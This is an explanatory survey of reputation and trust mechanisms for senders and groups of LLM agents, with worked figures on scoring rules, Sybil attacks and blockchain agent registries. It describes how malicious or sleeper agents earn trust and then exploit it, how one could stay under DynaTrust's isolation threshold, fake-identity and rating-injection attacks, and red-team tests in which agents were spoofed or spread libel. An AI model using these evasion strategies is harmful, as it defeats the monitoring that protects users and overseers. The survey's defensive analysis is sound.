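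Early standing could then reinforce itself, since a player that joins more teams has more chances to earn praise. This can happen even when the players are equally good. Suppose R repeatedly picks one of two equally reliable senders, with chances proportional to their numbers of past successes, and starts each with one imaginary success. In the long run, a sender's share of the picks is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so in half of all cases one sender gets more than three quarters of the picks. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. R can avoid this self-reinforcement by comparing success rates instead of totals, as long as it keeps trying both senders.

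Ellawela's result is a correlation in one group of five, and it doesn't show whether the advantage grew from game to game. An experimenter could test this by adding praise for a randomly chosen player to the notes before the first game, then checking whether that player's advantage grows or fades. Players showed some resistance to early standing. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player had now drawn an evil role. Memory also did no obvious harm to the good side. In matched sets of 60 games with five to ten players, evil won 40 with memory and 48 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

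### When trust updating helps a group

Trust updating can improve a group's accuracy if agents learn outcomes or make independent errors. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, simulated agents that judged whether a signal belonged to category A or B and then consulted another agent. Each agent updated its trust in its adviser by a moving average with a rate of 0.1. It scored the adviser on accuracy if it learned the right answer and on agreement if it didn't. Agreement could count for more when the agent was confident.

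When errors were independent, agents came to trust accurate agents more, even if they never learned the right answers. Giving less weight to advice from less trusted agents then made the accurate agents more accurate, but did not help the inaccurate ones. When half the agents leaned towards A from the start and the other half towards B, agents who never learned the right answers came to trust those who shared their leaning, although both halves were equally accurate. Regularly learning the right answers removed this preference.

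Agents' leanings also faded when they picked advisers at random and did not weight advice by trust, even if they never learned the outcomes of decisions. When they picked advisers by trust, their leanings could persist even if they learned the outcomes of 80 per cent of decisions, and could become extreme if they learned fewer than 40 per cent. Both figures come from runs in which the agents saw the signal without noise. R therefore has another reason to accept occasional messages from senders it distrusts, since those senders may be the only ones that do not share its errors.

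Distrust is also useful when some agents mislead. O'Connor and Weatherall's agents all report honest results, so ignoring any of them wastes good evidence. O'Connor and Weatherall point to a model by Holman and Bruner in which one biased agent keeps promoting the worse option. The group does better if the other agents can discount evidence they find unlikely, although some still fall under the biased agent's influence. In a model by Barrett, Mohseni and Skyrms, agents learn from past success whom to consult, and often become far more accurate than when they consulted others at random.

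The trust scores do not need to be exact. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (2022) reports that small errors in trust barely affect the accuracy of a weighted vote, while larger ones reduce it. The choice of which belief to score matters more. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) models agents that raise their trust in whoever was close to the truth, and distinguishes an agent's initial belief from the one it holds after hearing the others. R should score the initial belief, because only that one measures the agent's own ability.

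O'Connor and Weatherall suggest bringing in a neutral party to review the evidence once camps have formed. In their model with m = 2, an agent with a belief of 0.3 ignores one with a belief of 0.99, but both would listen to a mediator at 0.6. The mediator loses its influence on the doubtful agent if its own belief rises much faster than that agent's.

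## How senders behave once their record counts

Most of the scoring rules and simulations so far treat a sender's reliability as a fixed property, like the accuracy of a sensor. But a sender that knows R keeps a score can change what it says to raise that score. It may become more truthful, but it may also hide what it knows or earn trust in order to abuse it. This assumes that the sender keeps one identity, since one that can start again under a new name has less to lose.

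### What a sender stands to lose

Suppose each true message that R accepts is worth 1 to sender A, perhaps as a fee, and A values a point that arrives one message later at γ. A false message would bring A an amount g instead. R discovers the lie with probability d and then never accepts A's messages again. A's future dealings are worth γ + γ² + …, or γ / (1 − γ), so telling the truth pays as long as

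g − 1 ≤ d × γ / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, the future is worth 9, and A has no reason to tell a lie worth less than 10 if R always finds out. That limit falls to 5.5 if R finds out half the time, and to 1.9 if R finds out one time in ten. Judging outcomes therefore deters lies as well as correcting the score.

The incentive to be honest disappears if both sides know which message will be the last, by the same backward reasoning that applied to ALIGN's games. Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs can restore it. If R thinks A might be honest by nature, A gains from acting as if it were.

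Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers a receiver that doesn't know a sender's motives and can learn them only from what the sender does. A sender earns credibility by providing accurate and valuable information, and that credibility can sustain a long partnership without a binding contract.

### Reports that match expectations

A sender may score better by ignoring its own evidence. Suppose sender A inspects machines with a sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time, and everyone knows that 80 per cent of the machines are sound. Among 100 machines, the sensor indicates a fault in 14 of the 20 faulty ones and in 24 of the 80 sound ones. When it indicates a fault, the machine is still sound in 24 cases out of 38, or 63 per cent. To be right as often as possible, A should report "sound" whatever the sensor shows.

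This leaves R worse off. If a needless repair visit lowers R's payoff by 1 and catching a fault raises it by 3, a visit is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 0.25. An honest fault report raises that probability from 0.20 to 0.37.

| Over 100 machines | A reports what the sensor shows | A always reports "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Right messages | 70 | 80 |
| Beta score | 0.70 | 0.79 |
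| R's gain from repair visits | 18 | 0 |

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses advisers who want to appear well informed. In its simplest model, with two possible states and two possible signals, an adviser tells the truth only if neither state is too likely beforehand. If average accuracy is 0.7, each state's prior probability must be between 0.3 and 0.7. When signals can take any value on a continuous scale, full honesty is impossible except in special cases. In the paper's main examples, advisers shade their reports towards what the receiver already expects, because an extreme prediction suggests a bad signal.

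In *Professional Advice* (1999), an earlier version of the theory, advisers can still credibly convey the direction of their evidence but not its strength, and the receiver is slow to learn how able they are. The receiver in these models understands the adviser's incentives. If A reports "sound" every time, this receiver learns nothing about A when the machine turns out to be sound, whereas a receiver that only counts correct messages raises A's score.

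R can remove the incentive to conform in the machine example by giving more credit for correct answers that it thought less likely. It first records its probability for each answer, then divides the credit for a correct message by that probability. A correct report of "fault" then earns 1/0.2, or 5, and a correct "sound" earns 1/0.8, or 1.25. When the sensor indicates a fault, A can expect 1.84 from reporting "fault" and 0.79 from reporting "sound". When the sensor indicates no fault, A can expect 1.13 from reporting "sound" and 0.48 from reporting "fault", so in both cases it does better by reporting what the sensor indicates.

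This correction works only if A wants the highest average credit. A sender may instead want R to think it is exceptionally able. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that advisers who know their own ability exaggerate when the receiver expects them to state their actual beliefs, because abler advisers tend to hold more extreme beliefs. They cite earlier work by Bayarri and DeGroot in which a receiver multiplies each expert's weight by the probability the expert gave to what then happened, and experts again gain weight by misstating their beliefs. A contest in which only the top-scoring sender gets any work could also reward standing out.

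Experiments with people support part of the theory. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani asked participants to act as reporters whose reputation depended on a later check against the facts. Reporters told the truth more often when the facts were more uncertain beforehand, and when evaluators assumed that reporters always tell the truth.

Vong (2025), in *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information*, finds that R does best to ignore such a sender, however well informed, only when R's own prior information is of middling quality. Very good prior information can make the sender's reports more useful, because it encourages better communication.

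#### Avoiding the appearance of bias

A sender may also worry about what its message implies about its motives. In Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an honest adviser may withhold a true report because a biased adviser would have made the same report.

Suppose R thinks A is equally likely to be honest or to be biased and always recommend vendor X. An honest A would identify the better vendor 90 per cent of the time. X is better, and R later finds this out. If A recommends X, R's belief that A is honest falls from 0.50 to 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, because a biased sender was even more likely to recommend X. If A recommends the other vendor, R concludes that A must be honest, since a biased sender would never do that. Because the correct recommendation lowers A's standing and the wrong one raises it, A may give bad advice now if it wants R to listen to it on later and more important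 questions.

This distortion arises because R tries to infer motives, which Castelfranchi and Falcone consider essential to trust. A plain count of right messages avoids it by giving A credit for the true recommendation. R can reduce the distortion by relying more on outcomes when they are available, and by asking A about cases where a biased sender would have nothing to gain.

### Learning what an audience accepts

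Senders can gradually come to favour messages that receivers accept, even if they don't consider their own reputation. In *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*, Ye, Jung and colleagues (2026) simulate senders that learn what to say from earlier acceptances and rejections. Common ground here means the knowledge people assume they share. The messages are alternatives for the same purpose, such as competing slang terms, so none of them is true or false.

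For every item, each agent stores a certainty x, between −1 and 1, that others know it. A sender picks items with probabilities proportional to e^(5x). The receiver accepts with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−5x)), using its own certainty. The sender then moves its certainty a fifth of the way towards 1 after an acceptance and towards −1 after a rejection. A receiver that accepts also becomes more certain of the item, and its certainty about the items it did not hear fades.

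A single response has a large effect on a sender that is undecided between two items. At first, the sender is equally likely to choose either. After one acceptance, its certainty about the accepted item is 0.2 and it will choose that item 73 per cent of the time. After one rejection, it will choose the rejected item 27 per cent of the time.

Some responses never reach the sender, which must interpret the silence. Ye and colleagues ran the model with 500 agents in a network of close-knit neighbourhoods. In a setting meant to resemble face-to-face conversation, the sender missed 10 per cent of responses and treated silence as rejection. With up to eight items, the population usually settled on one common ground, and with sixteen it split into two groups on average. In one meant to resemble online exchange, the sender missed half the responses and treated silence as neutral. The population then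 split into about two groups with two items and about twelve with sixteen.

When senders took silence as acceptance and could choose from eight or sixteen items, common ground often collapsed. More than 30 per cent of the agents belonged to no group, because each kept sending what it believed others had accepted. A single common ground was most likely when senders missed many responses and treated every silence as rejection, which quickly eliminated most items.

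Ye and colleagues therefore suggest norms or platform designs that make silence count as rejection. That may help people coordinate, but it is a poor rule for agents that report facts. Suppose receivers accept everything a sender says, but half of their responses get lost. The sender then counts as many rejections as acceptances, so its certainty from sending stays near zero and it may stop reporting something useful. Explicit replies would avoid this, especially if R distinguishes "I think this is false" from "I knew this already".

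The model keeps no record of individual partners, so a sender learns what audiences in general accept. A sender that remembered individual receivers could tell each one what it likes to hear. The receiver would then find that the sender often agreed with it, and would reward the sender if it scored agreement instead of outcomes.

### Building trust and spending it

Sobel's theory also describes when an agent gains by using its reputation to deceive. A sender with hostile aims has reason to behave like a friend at first, because R will then let it influence more decisions. In the incentive condition above, A's gain from a lie can vary between messages. If discovery is certain and A's future is worth 9, A can tell the truth whenever a lie is worth less than 10 and wait for a better opportunity, so R sees a perfect record until A lies.

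A score that counts messages equally can stay high even when the receiver has lost more than it gained. Suppose R gains 1 from each of twenty true messages from A, then loses 50 from one false message. A's beta score is then 21/23, or 0.91, although R has a net loss of 30. If R follows any sender that scores above 0.5, it would stop following A only after 19 more such lies.

Under Jøsang and Ismail's rule, R can weight each message by how much depended on it. The false message then counts as 50 false messages, and A's score falls to 21/72, or 0.29. R would not accept A's next message, but R has already lost the 50.

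Stake-weighted scores are also much less certain. A's 21 messages carry only about as much information as 2 equally weighted ones, by a common measure that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights (70² / 2,520). An honest sender that makes one mistake on an important matter gets the same score, 0.29, as a deliberate cheat. The weighting also makes trust easier to earn, since one true message with a stake of 50 lifts a newcomer from 0.50 to 0.98. R has to set the stakes before it knows the outcome, or it will tend to rate failures as more important than successes.

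R can do more by requiring a higher score before it accepts a message. If R would gain 1 from a true message and lose 50 from a false one, it should accept only if the probability that the message is true exceeds 50/51, or about 0.98. After twenty true messages, A's score is 21/22, or about 0.95, so R should have refused the next one. A would need to send 50 true messages to pass, and R would by then have gained 50 from them, as much as it would lose from a false one.

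The threshold gives no such protection when R would gain 50 from a true message and lose 50 from a false one, because R should then accept at any probability above one half. It also uses a score from small matters to predict conduct in large ones, which fails against a strategic sender. R can keep separate scores for low and high stakes, and require some high-stakes record before relying on a sender when the stakes are high. This resembles the defence that worked for Xia and Wang when an attacker exploited trust earned in another skill. But high-stakes messages are rare, so R will have little evidence on them and will need other checks, such as a second source or its own inspection.

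### MiniRep: checking the message as well as the record

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, built a system for groups of LLM agents that answer the same question, some of which may turn malicious after behaving well. It is designed for debates, though in the main tests the agents answered once and did not talk. Before it combines their answers, MiniRep assesses each one in three ways:

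- It measures how far the answer agrees with the others, and treats agents that run on the same model as one source.
- A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters estimates whether the answer is correct.
- Another small network looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that the other agents agree.

An above-average answer raises the agent's weight for that question, and signs of manipulation reduce it sharply. If the system blocks an answer, the agent's weight drops to almost nothing, however good its record. Three equally weighted agents running on the same model together count for at most 1.11 times as much as one.

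MiniRep then updates each agent's record, which includes a long-term average of its quality and a recent average that falls faster than it rises. MiniRep restricts a flagged agent for at least three questions, and the agent's record of suspicious behaviour fades faster after a run of good answers. MiniRep relies on its own estimates for these judgements because it does not receive the correct answers.

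The tests used ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks each in mathematics, programming and the labelling of emotions in text. Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including equal voting, a beta score and a version of EigenTrust adapted to a shared source of ratings. In one test, malicious agents behaved well for 30 tasks and attacked on the remaining 70. The table gives the percentage of programming tasks that each method solved with a team of mostly strong models:

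| Agents that turned | Equal voting | Beta score | EigenTrust | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| From higher-ranked models | 45 | 75 | 78 | 81 |
| First random selection | 46 | 76 | 81 | 82 |
| Second random selection | 45 | 75 | 79 | 82 |
| From lower-ranked models | 48 | 80 | 79 | 81 |

Once the attack began, all three record-based methods did far better than equal voting. MiniRep solved only one to three more tasks than EigenTrust. In another test, the malicious agents again waited for 30 tasks before attacking, but only some of them attacked at a time. That attack did little damage even under equal voting, which solved 78 to 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 79 to 83 per cent for MiniRep.

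MiniRep's clearest advantage was in mathematics. Averaged over 112 combinations of team, malicious members and type of attack, it solved 62.0 per cent of the problems, against 54.4 for the beta score. Much of that lead had little to do with resisting attacks, since without them the figures were 66.8 and 55.3 per cent. The attacks lowered MiniRep's result by 4.8 points and the beta score's by only 0.9. MiniRep also has the assessment of an answer before it decides, while the other methods use that assessment only to update their records for later tasks. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for checking the current message than for MiniRep's way of keeping a record.

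The detector itself missed most attacks. On the five types of attack used to train it, including both tests with delayed attacks, it flagged 35 per cent of malicious answers in mathematics, 25 per cent in emotion labelling and 9 per cent in programming. It wrongly flagged 9, 12 and 5 per cent of the other answers, respectively. Rates were similar on two kinds of error left out of the training. The model that estimates correctness gave low marks to 98 per cent of malicious answers in mathematics, but also to 45 per cent of the rest, some of which were honest mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did not test the system without these learned components, so how much the components contribute is unknown.

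The system also flags at most three of the ten agents on any task, the same as the number of malicious agents in the tests. With more attackers, some would go unflagged even if the detector recognised them all. MiniRep gives every task equal weight in the record, so an agent could give wrong answers only on the few tasks that matter most. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers that know how the screening models work and write wrong answers designed to pass them.

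### DynaTrust: penalising bad conduct more heavily

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defends teams of LLM agents against sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger appears. A small language model first checks every instruction that one agent sends another. If it finds the instruction harmful or ambiguous, a jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise votes on it. Each vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score and stated confidence.

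The verdict then changes the sender's beta score. A safe instruction adds to the good count, and an unsafe one adds a much larger amount to the bad count. Both amounts grow with the importance of the task. If the score falls below 0.3, the system cuts the sender off and replaces it with a new copy that has the same role but none of the old memory.

Li and colleagues tested this on programming teams built with four agent frameworks and five language models, with about five ordinary tasks for every malicious one. They also tested a zero-trust rule that isolates an agent at its first failed check. The average results, in per cent, were:

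| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.4 | – |
| Zero-trust rule | 94.8 | 66.5 | 15.3 |
| DynaTrust | 92.4 | 84.9 | 2.2 |

Tolerating some failed checks lowered DynaTrust's protection by 2.4 points but raised the share of ordinary work it completed by 18 points. AgentShield, an existing defence that judges each interaction separately, blocked 48.7 per cent of attacks. DynaTrust without its changing trust scores blocked about 80 per cent on average, with 6.6 per cent false alarms. The changing scores therefore helped, but most of DynaTrust's advantage over AgentShield came from other parts of the system.

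In a case study by Li and colleagues, the system took until turn 69 of 100 to isolate a sleeper agent that mixed attacks with useful work. The agent's score dropped at each attack and then partly recovered, although Li and colleagues say that one clearly malicious act can make trust collapse. The late isolation does less harm if the jury blocks each attack as it comes, but an attack that the jury misses counts as good conduct and raises the agent's score.

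The update rule also has no forgetting factor to discount older instructions, so a long good record protects an agent. Suppose an unsafe instruction counts ten times as much as a safe one. After 10 safe instructions, three unsafe ones bring the score below 0.3, but after 100 safe ones it takes 24. A patient agent could make almost one instruction in five unsafe and stay above 0.3 indefinitely. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, two unsafe instructions in a row would be enough instead of 24, but a bad record would also fade sooner.

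Replacing the agent helps if the corruption is in its memory. If the trigger is part of the underlying model, the new copy has it too, and starts with a clean trust score. The auditors look for harmful instructions, not false statements, so a wrong measurement in an innocent-looking message could pass and raise the sender's trust score.

An agent that builds up trust also gains more weight as a juror. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group could dominate the jury in one field and approve its own members' instructions. Good conduct would then have given these agents influence over the verdicts that determine everyone's scores, including their own.

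## Forged records and changing identities

A sender can raise its score without sending better messages if it can falsify the record. It might get accomplices to praise it, slander a rival, pose as many witnesses, or escape a bad record by taking a new name. R keeps its own counts, so the first three methods mainly distort its scores for senders it knows through others' reports, which in a large population means most senders.

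### False praise and slander

Suppose honest witnesses report that C has sent 2 right messages and 8 wrong ones, which gives it a score of 0.25. If a confederate of C then tells R about 30 right messages that C never sent, the score rises to 0.79. Slander can lower a score in the same way. R has received 8 right messages and 2 wrong ones from A, which gives A a score of 0.75. If a rival then reports 30 errors that A never made, the score falls to 0.21.

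R can weight each witness by how well its earlier reports matched R's own experience, as TRAVOS does, or limit how many messages any one witness can count for. The table assumes a weight of 0.1 for the false witness and a limit of 5 messages.

| False report | Score before | No defence | Weighted witness | Limit of 5 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 right messages from C | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
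| 30 wrong messages from A | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

With a threshold of 0.5, R rejects C and accepts A under either defence. The weighting requires a history with the witness. The limit works even on a witness's first report, but it discards most of what a well-informed honest witness knows.

EigenTrust limits slander by replacing negative ratings with zero. A rival can withhold its own trust from A but can't cancel the trust that others give. The same rule applies to an honest agent's warning about C, so the warning can't cancel the trust that others give C.

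### Many names for one sender

A limit per witness fails if one sender can pose as six witnesses. Six fake names that each report 5 right messages bring C back to 0.79. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many identities to gain more influence than it could have under one. Weighting doesn't stop it either if R gives unfamiliar witnesses partial weight. At a weight of 0.5, C needs twelve names to get the same result.

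R could instead set one limit for all unfamiliar witnesses together. If they count for at most 5 messages in total, C cannot get above 0.47, however many names it invents. Honest strangers share the same limit, so R learns little from them. Alternatively, R can look for signs that several names have the same owner, such as a common source of money, and let each owner count once.

### A new name and a clean record

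C can also switch to a new name. Its score then rises from 0.25 to a newcomer's 0.50, and R accepts its next message. If that message is a lie, the score falls to 0.33 and R rejects its messages, but C can switch names again and get another lie accepted. Starting every sender with three imaginary right messages and one wrong protects good senders against early bad luck, but it also lets C get three lies accepted under each new name instead of one.

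R can start newcomers below the threshold. If R credits each new name with one imaginary right message and three wrong ones, the name scores 0.25, and R has to check two right messages from it, without relying on them, before accepting the third. A liar must then send some right messages for each lie, but R also doesn't rely on the first two messages from any honest newcomer.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) show that some such loss is unavoidable when new names are free. In their model, agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both refuse, neither gets anything. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 and the other gets 2. Every agent can look up the history of every name. In each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the agents.

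With permanent names, a simple rule can sustain full cooperation: cooperate, except with an agent that broke the rule in the last round. An agent that breaks the rule gains 1 immediately, but in the next round it has to cooperate while its partner refuses, so it loses 1 instead of earning 1. This penalty of 2 deters the agent if it has at least an even chance of still being present in the next round.

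If agents can change their names at will, the agent escapes the penalty by renaming itself and can earn 2 in every round. To remove this advantage, the others have to treat newcomers badly too, because any newcomer may be an old offender. In what Friedman and Resnick call paying dues, newcomers accept poor treatment from established agents until they have built a good record. Suppose a tenth of the agents are new in each round, and newcomers cooperate with established agents, who refuse to cooperate in return. About 18 per cent of pairs then match a newcomer with an established agent, and each such pair earns 1 in total instead of 2. Even if all other pairs cooperate, the average payoff per agent falls from 1 to 0.91.

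The agents could spare newcomers by distrusting them only when an established agent misbehaved in the previous round. That works if nobody makes mistakes. But if 1,000 established agents each make a mistake once in 100 rounds, only about one round in 23,000 is free of mistakes, so the agents would distrust newcomers almost all the time. Friedman and Resnick prove that, with a small but lasting rate of mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population achieves substantially more cooperation than paying dues.

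The result no longer applies if players must pay for names. In the game above, a fee of 1 per name cancels the gain from refusing and renaming in every round, so the others can trust newcomers. The fee also keeps out anyone who expects to earn less than it. Friedman and Resnick also propose an identifier that each person can get only once per community, from an issuer that hides the holder's real identity. For software agents, the issuer would have to tie the identifier to the person or company that runs them, since an operator could otherwise request one for every copy of an agent.

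### Why identical rules for everyone fail

A fee makes fake names expensive, but designers would prefer a formula that fake names can't exploit at all. Cheng and Friedman (2005) prove in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric formula can do this, except a useless one that gives everybody the same score. Traupman explains that a reputation is symmetric if relabelling the agents leaves the scores unchanged, so the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and no agent has a special role.

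Symmetric formulas fail because an attacker can copy the whole pattern of ratings. In the EigenTrust example, R, A and B ended with standings of 0.24, 0.47 and 0.29. Suppose C registers three names, R′, A′ and B′, and makes them rate one another exactly as R, A and B do. If all six start with equal standing, each group keeps half of the total, so A and A′ tie for first place with 0.24 each, even though C has never helped anyone. No symmetric formula can rank A above A′, because the ratings stay the same if the two groups change places.

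A formula can break the tie by starting from an agent that the receiver already trusts, as EigenTrust does with its pre-trusted agents. If R is that agent and gets a tenth of everyone's trust, C's group loses a tenth of its standing each round and gets none back, so its standing shrinks toward zero.

Cheng and Friedman also give conditions under which such asymmetric formulas resist fake identities. Their formulas follow paths or flows of trust through the network. Suppose R extends 6 units of trust to A and 2 to B, and A extends 1 unit to C. C can create a hundred names that trust one another without limit, but R's trust can reach them only through the 1 unit that A extends to C. *AgentValve* (2026), a system for authorising payments in open AI markets, relies on the same principle.

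C can still get more trust by winning over honest agents. If those are LLM agents that readily vouch for a friendly stranger, the protection is weak. An agent's score can also now differ from one receiver to another, and a newcomer for whom nobody vouches scores zero even if it is honest, so the method still imposes a form of dues. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) tolerates some gain from fake identities but limits its size.

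### Whose record is it?

All these defences rely on a name continuing to refer to the same sender. But an LLM agent's behaviour depends on its model, its prompt (the instructions it runs on), its memory and its tools. Its operator can change any of these without changing the agent's name.

Suppose an agent has sent 90 correct messages and 10 incorrect ones when its operator switches to another model. R can keep the record, delete it, or keep a tenth of each count as a starting estimate. The last two columns show the agent's score after 20 more messages if the new model is correct 60 or 90 per cent of the time, respectively.

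| What R keeps | Score at the switch | New model right 60% | New model right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| A tenth | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

If R keeps the whole old record, it masks the decline. Keeping a tenth lets R see much of the decline, and R loses almost nothing if the switch was harmless. R has to know that a change took place, and how much it should keep depends on the change, since a new model can alter an agent's accuracy far more than a corrected spelling in its prompt.

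If an operator runs 100 identical copies of an agent under different names, an error by one is evidence about all of them, so R would learn faster by pooling their records. Once the copies have different memories or tools, R should keep separate records again. For deliberate deception, a record of the operator may be more useful than any of these, because an operator that wants its agents to lie can give the same instructions to any model.

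### The argument that reputation has no footing

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) conclude in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation is the wrong way to govern LLM agents. They describe reputation as both a prediction and a punishment. Passengers expect worse service from a driver with a low rating, and the driver gets less work. Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for reputation to work, including that the rated party persists, behaves consistently, remembers what happened, cares about its standing and can't easily get a new identity. They trace all eight to the human body, which lasts, suffers and is hard to duplicate.

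They argue that LLM agents lack this foundation. A prompt can change an agent's character, and its model doesn't learn from punishment while in use, because its weights stay fixed. An operator can delete any memory of the punishment. Attackers can also corrupt stored memories, and Hu and colleagues cite a method that planted false ones with 98.2 per cent success just by sending queries.

Hu and colleagues describe three ways an operator can make an agent's record misleading. The operator can replace the system behind a well-rated name, discard a badly rated name, or clone a trusted agent and modify the clone, which then benefits from its resemblance to the original. The title of their paper refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states with gaps in memory between them. Courts have never settled whether to hold each state responsible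 or the person as a whole. Hu and colleagues consider LLM agents a harder case because their versions don't share a body.

The claim about punishment seems overstated. In ALIGN's games, o4-mini cooperated when the future mattered enough and almost never otherwise. A model can therefore respond to the threat of losing its standing without suffering from the loss, if its input describes the threat. Operators also lose money when nobody wants to use their agents. Hu and colleagues accept that operators can bear the consequences now, but expect this to become less true as agents delegate to other agents and some run without an owner.

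Their objection to prediction is stronger, but it doesn't rule out records altogether. They criticise older trust models for assuming that behaviour stays the same, but Jøsang and Ismail included a forgetting factor because behaviour may change. Even with a forgetting factor, R reflects a change in an agent only after the agent has made errors.

Hu and colleagues prefer to constrain and monitor agents as they act. One of their proposals, configuration binding, uses cryptography to link an agent's identity to its model, prompt, tools and memory. Any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Hu and colleagues thus concede that a record can be informative as long as the configuration stays the same. Taken literally, however, the rule would leave many agents with no record, because their memory changes with almost every exchange. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that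 they haven't settled how fine-grained the binding should be. Binding the record only to the model, prompt and tools, and carrying over part of the record after a change, would avoid constant resets, but R would not reflect changes in memory.

### Proofs, deposits and limits on action

In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, two of the same authors, Hu and Rong (2025), had earlier compared six bases for trust between agents and found none sufficient alone. For actions with serious consequences, they recommended relying on cryptographic proof and deposits, with reputation as an additional signal.

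One form of proof is attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement identifying the program it is running. R can then check whether the version behind a name is the one that earned the record. A match shows that the record applies, but not that the next message is true. R also depends on the model's host to cooperate, and on hardware that has weaknesses.

A deposit gives the sender something to lose even if its name is new. Suppose a lie is worth 10 to C, and R can prove half of all lies. A deposit of 20 then makes C's expected loss equal to its gain. C can't avoid the risk by renaming itself, because every name needs its own deposit. Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable, but they consider this economic regulation, not reputation.

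Deposits favour rich senders, and they deter only lies that somebody can prove. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider) studies networks where the same deposit can back several services. It finds that no rule for confiscating deposits can prevent both attacks in which the attacker keeps its other identities out of danger and attacks in which several of its identities take part.

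R can also limit what a sender can do. If R lets an agent spend at most 5 units of its money on a job, R can't lose more than 5 that way, whatever the agent's record. With factual reports, R has to limit its own response instead. If a stranger reports a fire, R might send one robot but wait for a second source before evacuating the building.

### Ratings in an open registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and on compatible networks. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Any account can rate an agent, except those of its registered owner and operators. An owner can get around this rule by rating the agent from a new account.

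Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings. They measured the following shares, in per cent:

| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| Ratings with no declared payment or task behind them | 98.7 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
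| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5 | 59.2 | 90.6 |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4 | 96.3 | 92.6 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once these are removed | 15.8 | 77.9 | 86.8 |

A flag means that the money first paid into several reviewers' accounts traces back to the same source. This doesn't prove that one party controls the accounts, because an exchange or a platform can fund accounts for many unrelated users. But Xiong and colleagues also found that reviewers in the largest groups gave one agent after another the same scores and labels, which suggests automated rating more than independent opinion. The shares without any declared payment or task don't depend on the flags.

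The flagged ratings raised some agents' scores and lowered others. For agents that also had unflagged ratings, the median effect was an increase of 11.0 points on Ethereum, a decrease of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and a decrease of 0.2 on Base.

Xiong and colleagues separately calculated how easily an attacker could manipulate scores. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its summary function takes a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, an attacker can move the average to a target t with a single rating of

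(n + 1) × t − n × m

An agent with four ratings that average 60 therefore reaches 90 with one rating of 210. If the reader caps ratings at 100, the attacker needs 12 top ratings, which cost about 3 cents in total at the median price on Base of $0.0027 per rating. Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, but that alone would not protect this agent, because five fake ratings outnumber four real ones. So they also recommend limiting each owner's influence and requiring evidence of a real transaction. C could still produce that evidence by paying itself from another account.

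On all three networks, the median agent needed just one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. This describes a possible attack rather than an actual one, and Xiong and colleagues didn't investigate whether manipulated ratings had caused anyone a loss.

ERC-8004's summary function requires a receiver to name the reviewers to count, so it can start from reviewers it trusts, as Cheng and Friedman's result suggests it should. The standard's designers didn't intend the plain average of all ratings to serve as a trust score. But a receiver new to the registry doesn't know which reviewers to name, and the designers expected others to supply ratings of reviewers, which did not yet exist. Identities on the registry are also transferable tokens, so an owner could sell a good record together with its name.

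### Votes and rumours among LLM agents

Moltbook, a social platform modelled on Reddit and open only to AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch, according to *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues. Agents can vote on posts, but the number of accounts doesn't show how many independent operators run them, so a large vote total may represent far fewer separate judgements. This is a reason to treat vote totals with caution, though it doesn't show that anyone has rigged them.

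Shapira and colleagues ran a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to make LLM agents misbehave. Some agents were vulnerable to identity spoofing, in which someone poses as another person or agent, and some passed on libel to one another. If R checks only the displayed name, an impostor can use A's good record without changing it. A digital signature would let R detect this, unless the impostor has also stolen A's signing key.

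Staged attacks have also succeeded on a larger system where agents vote on one another's contributions. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform with more than 100 LLM agents, each acting for a person. The agents posted in forums and exchanged private messages. An agent with a low score lost access to some tools.

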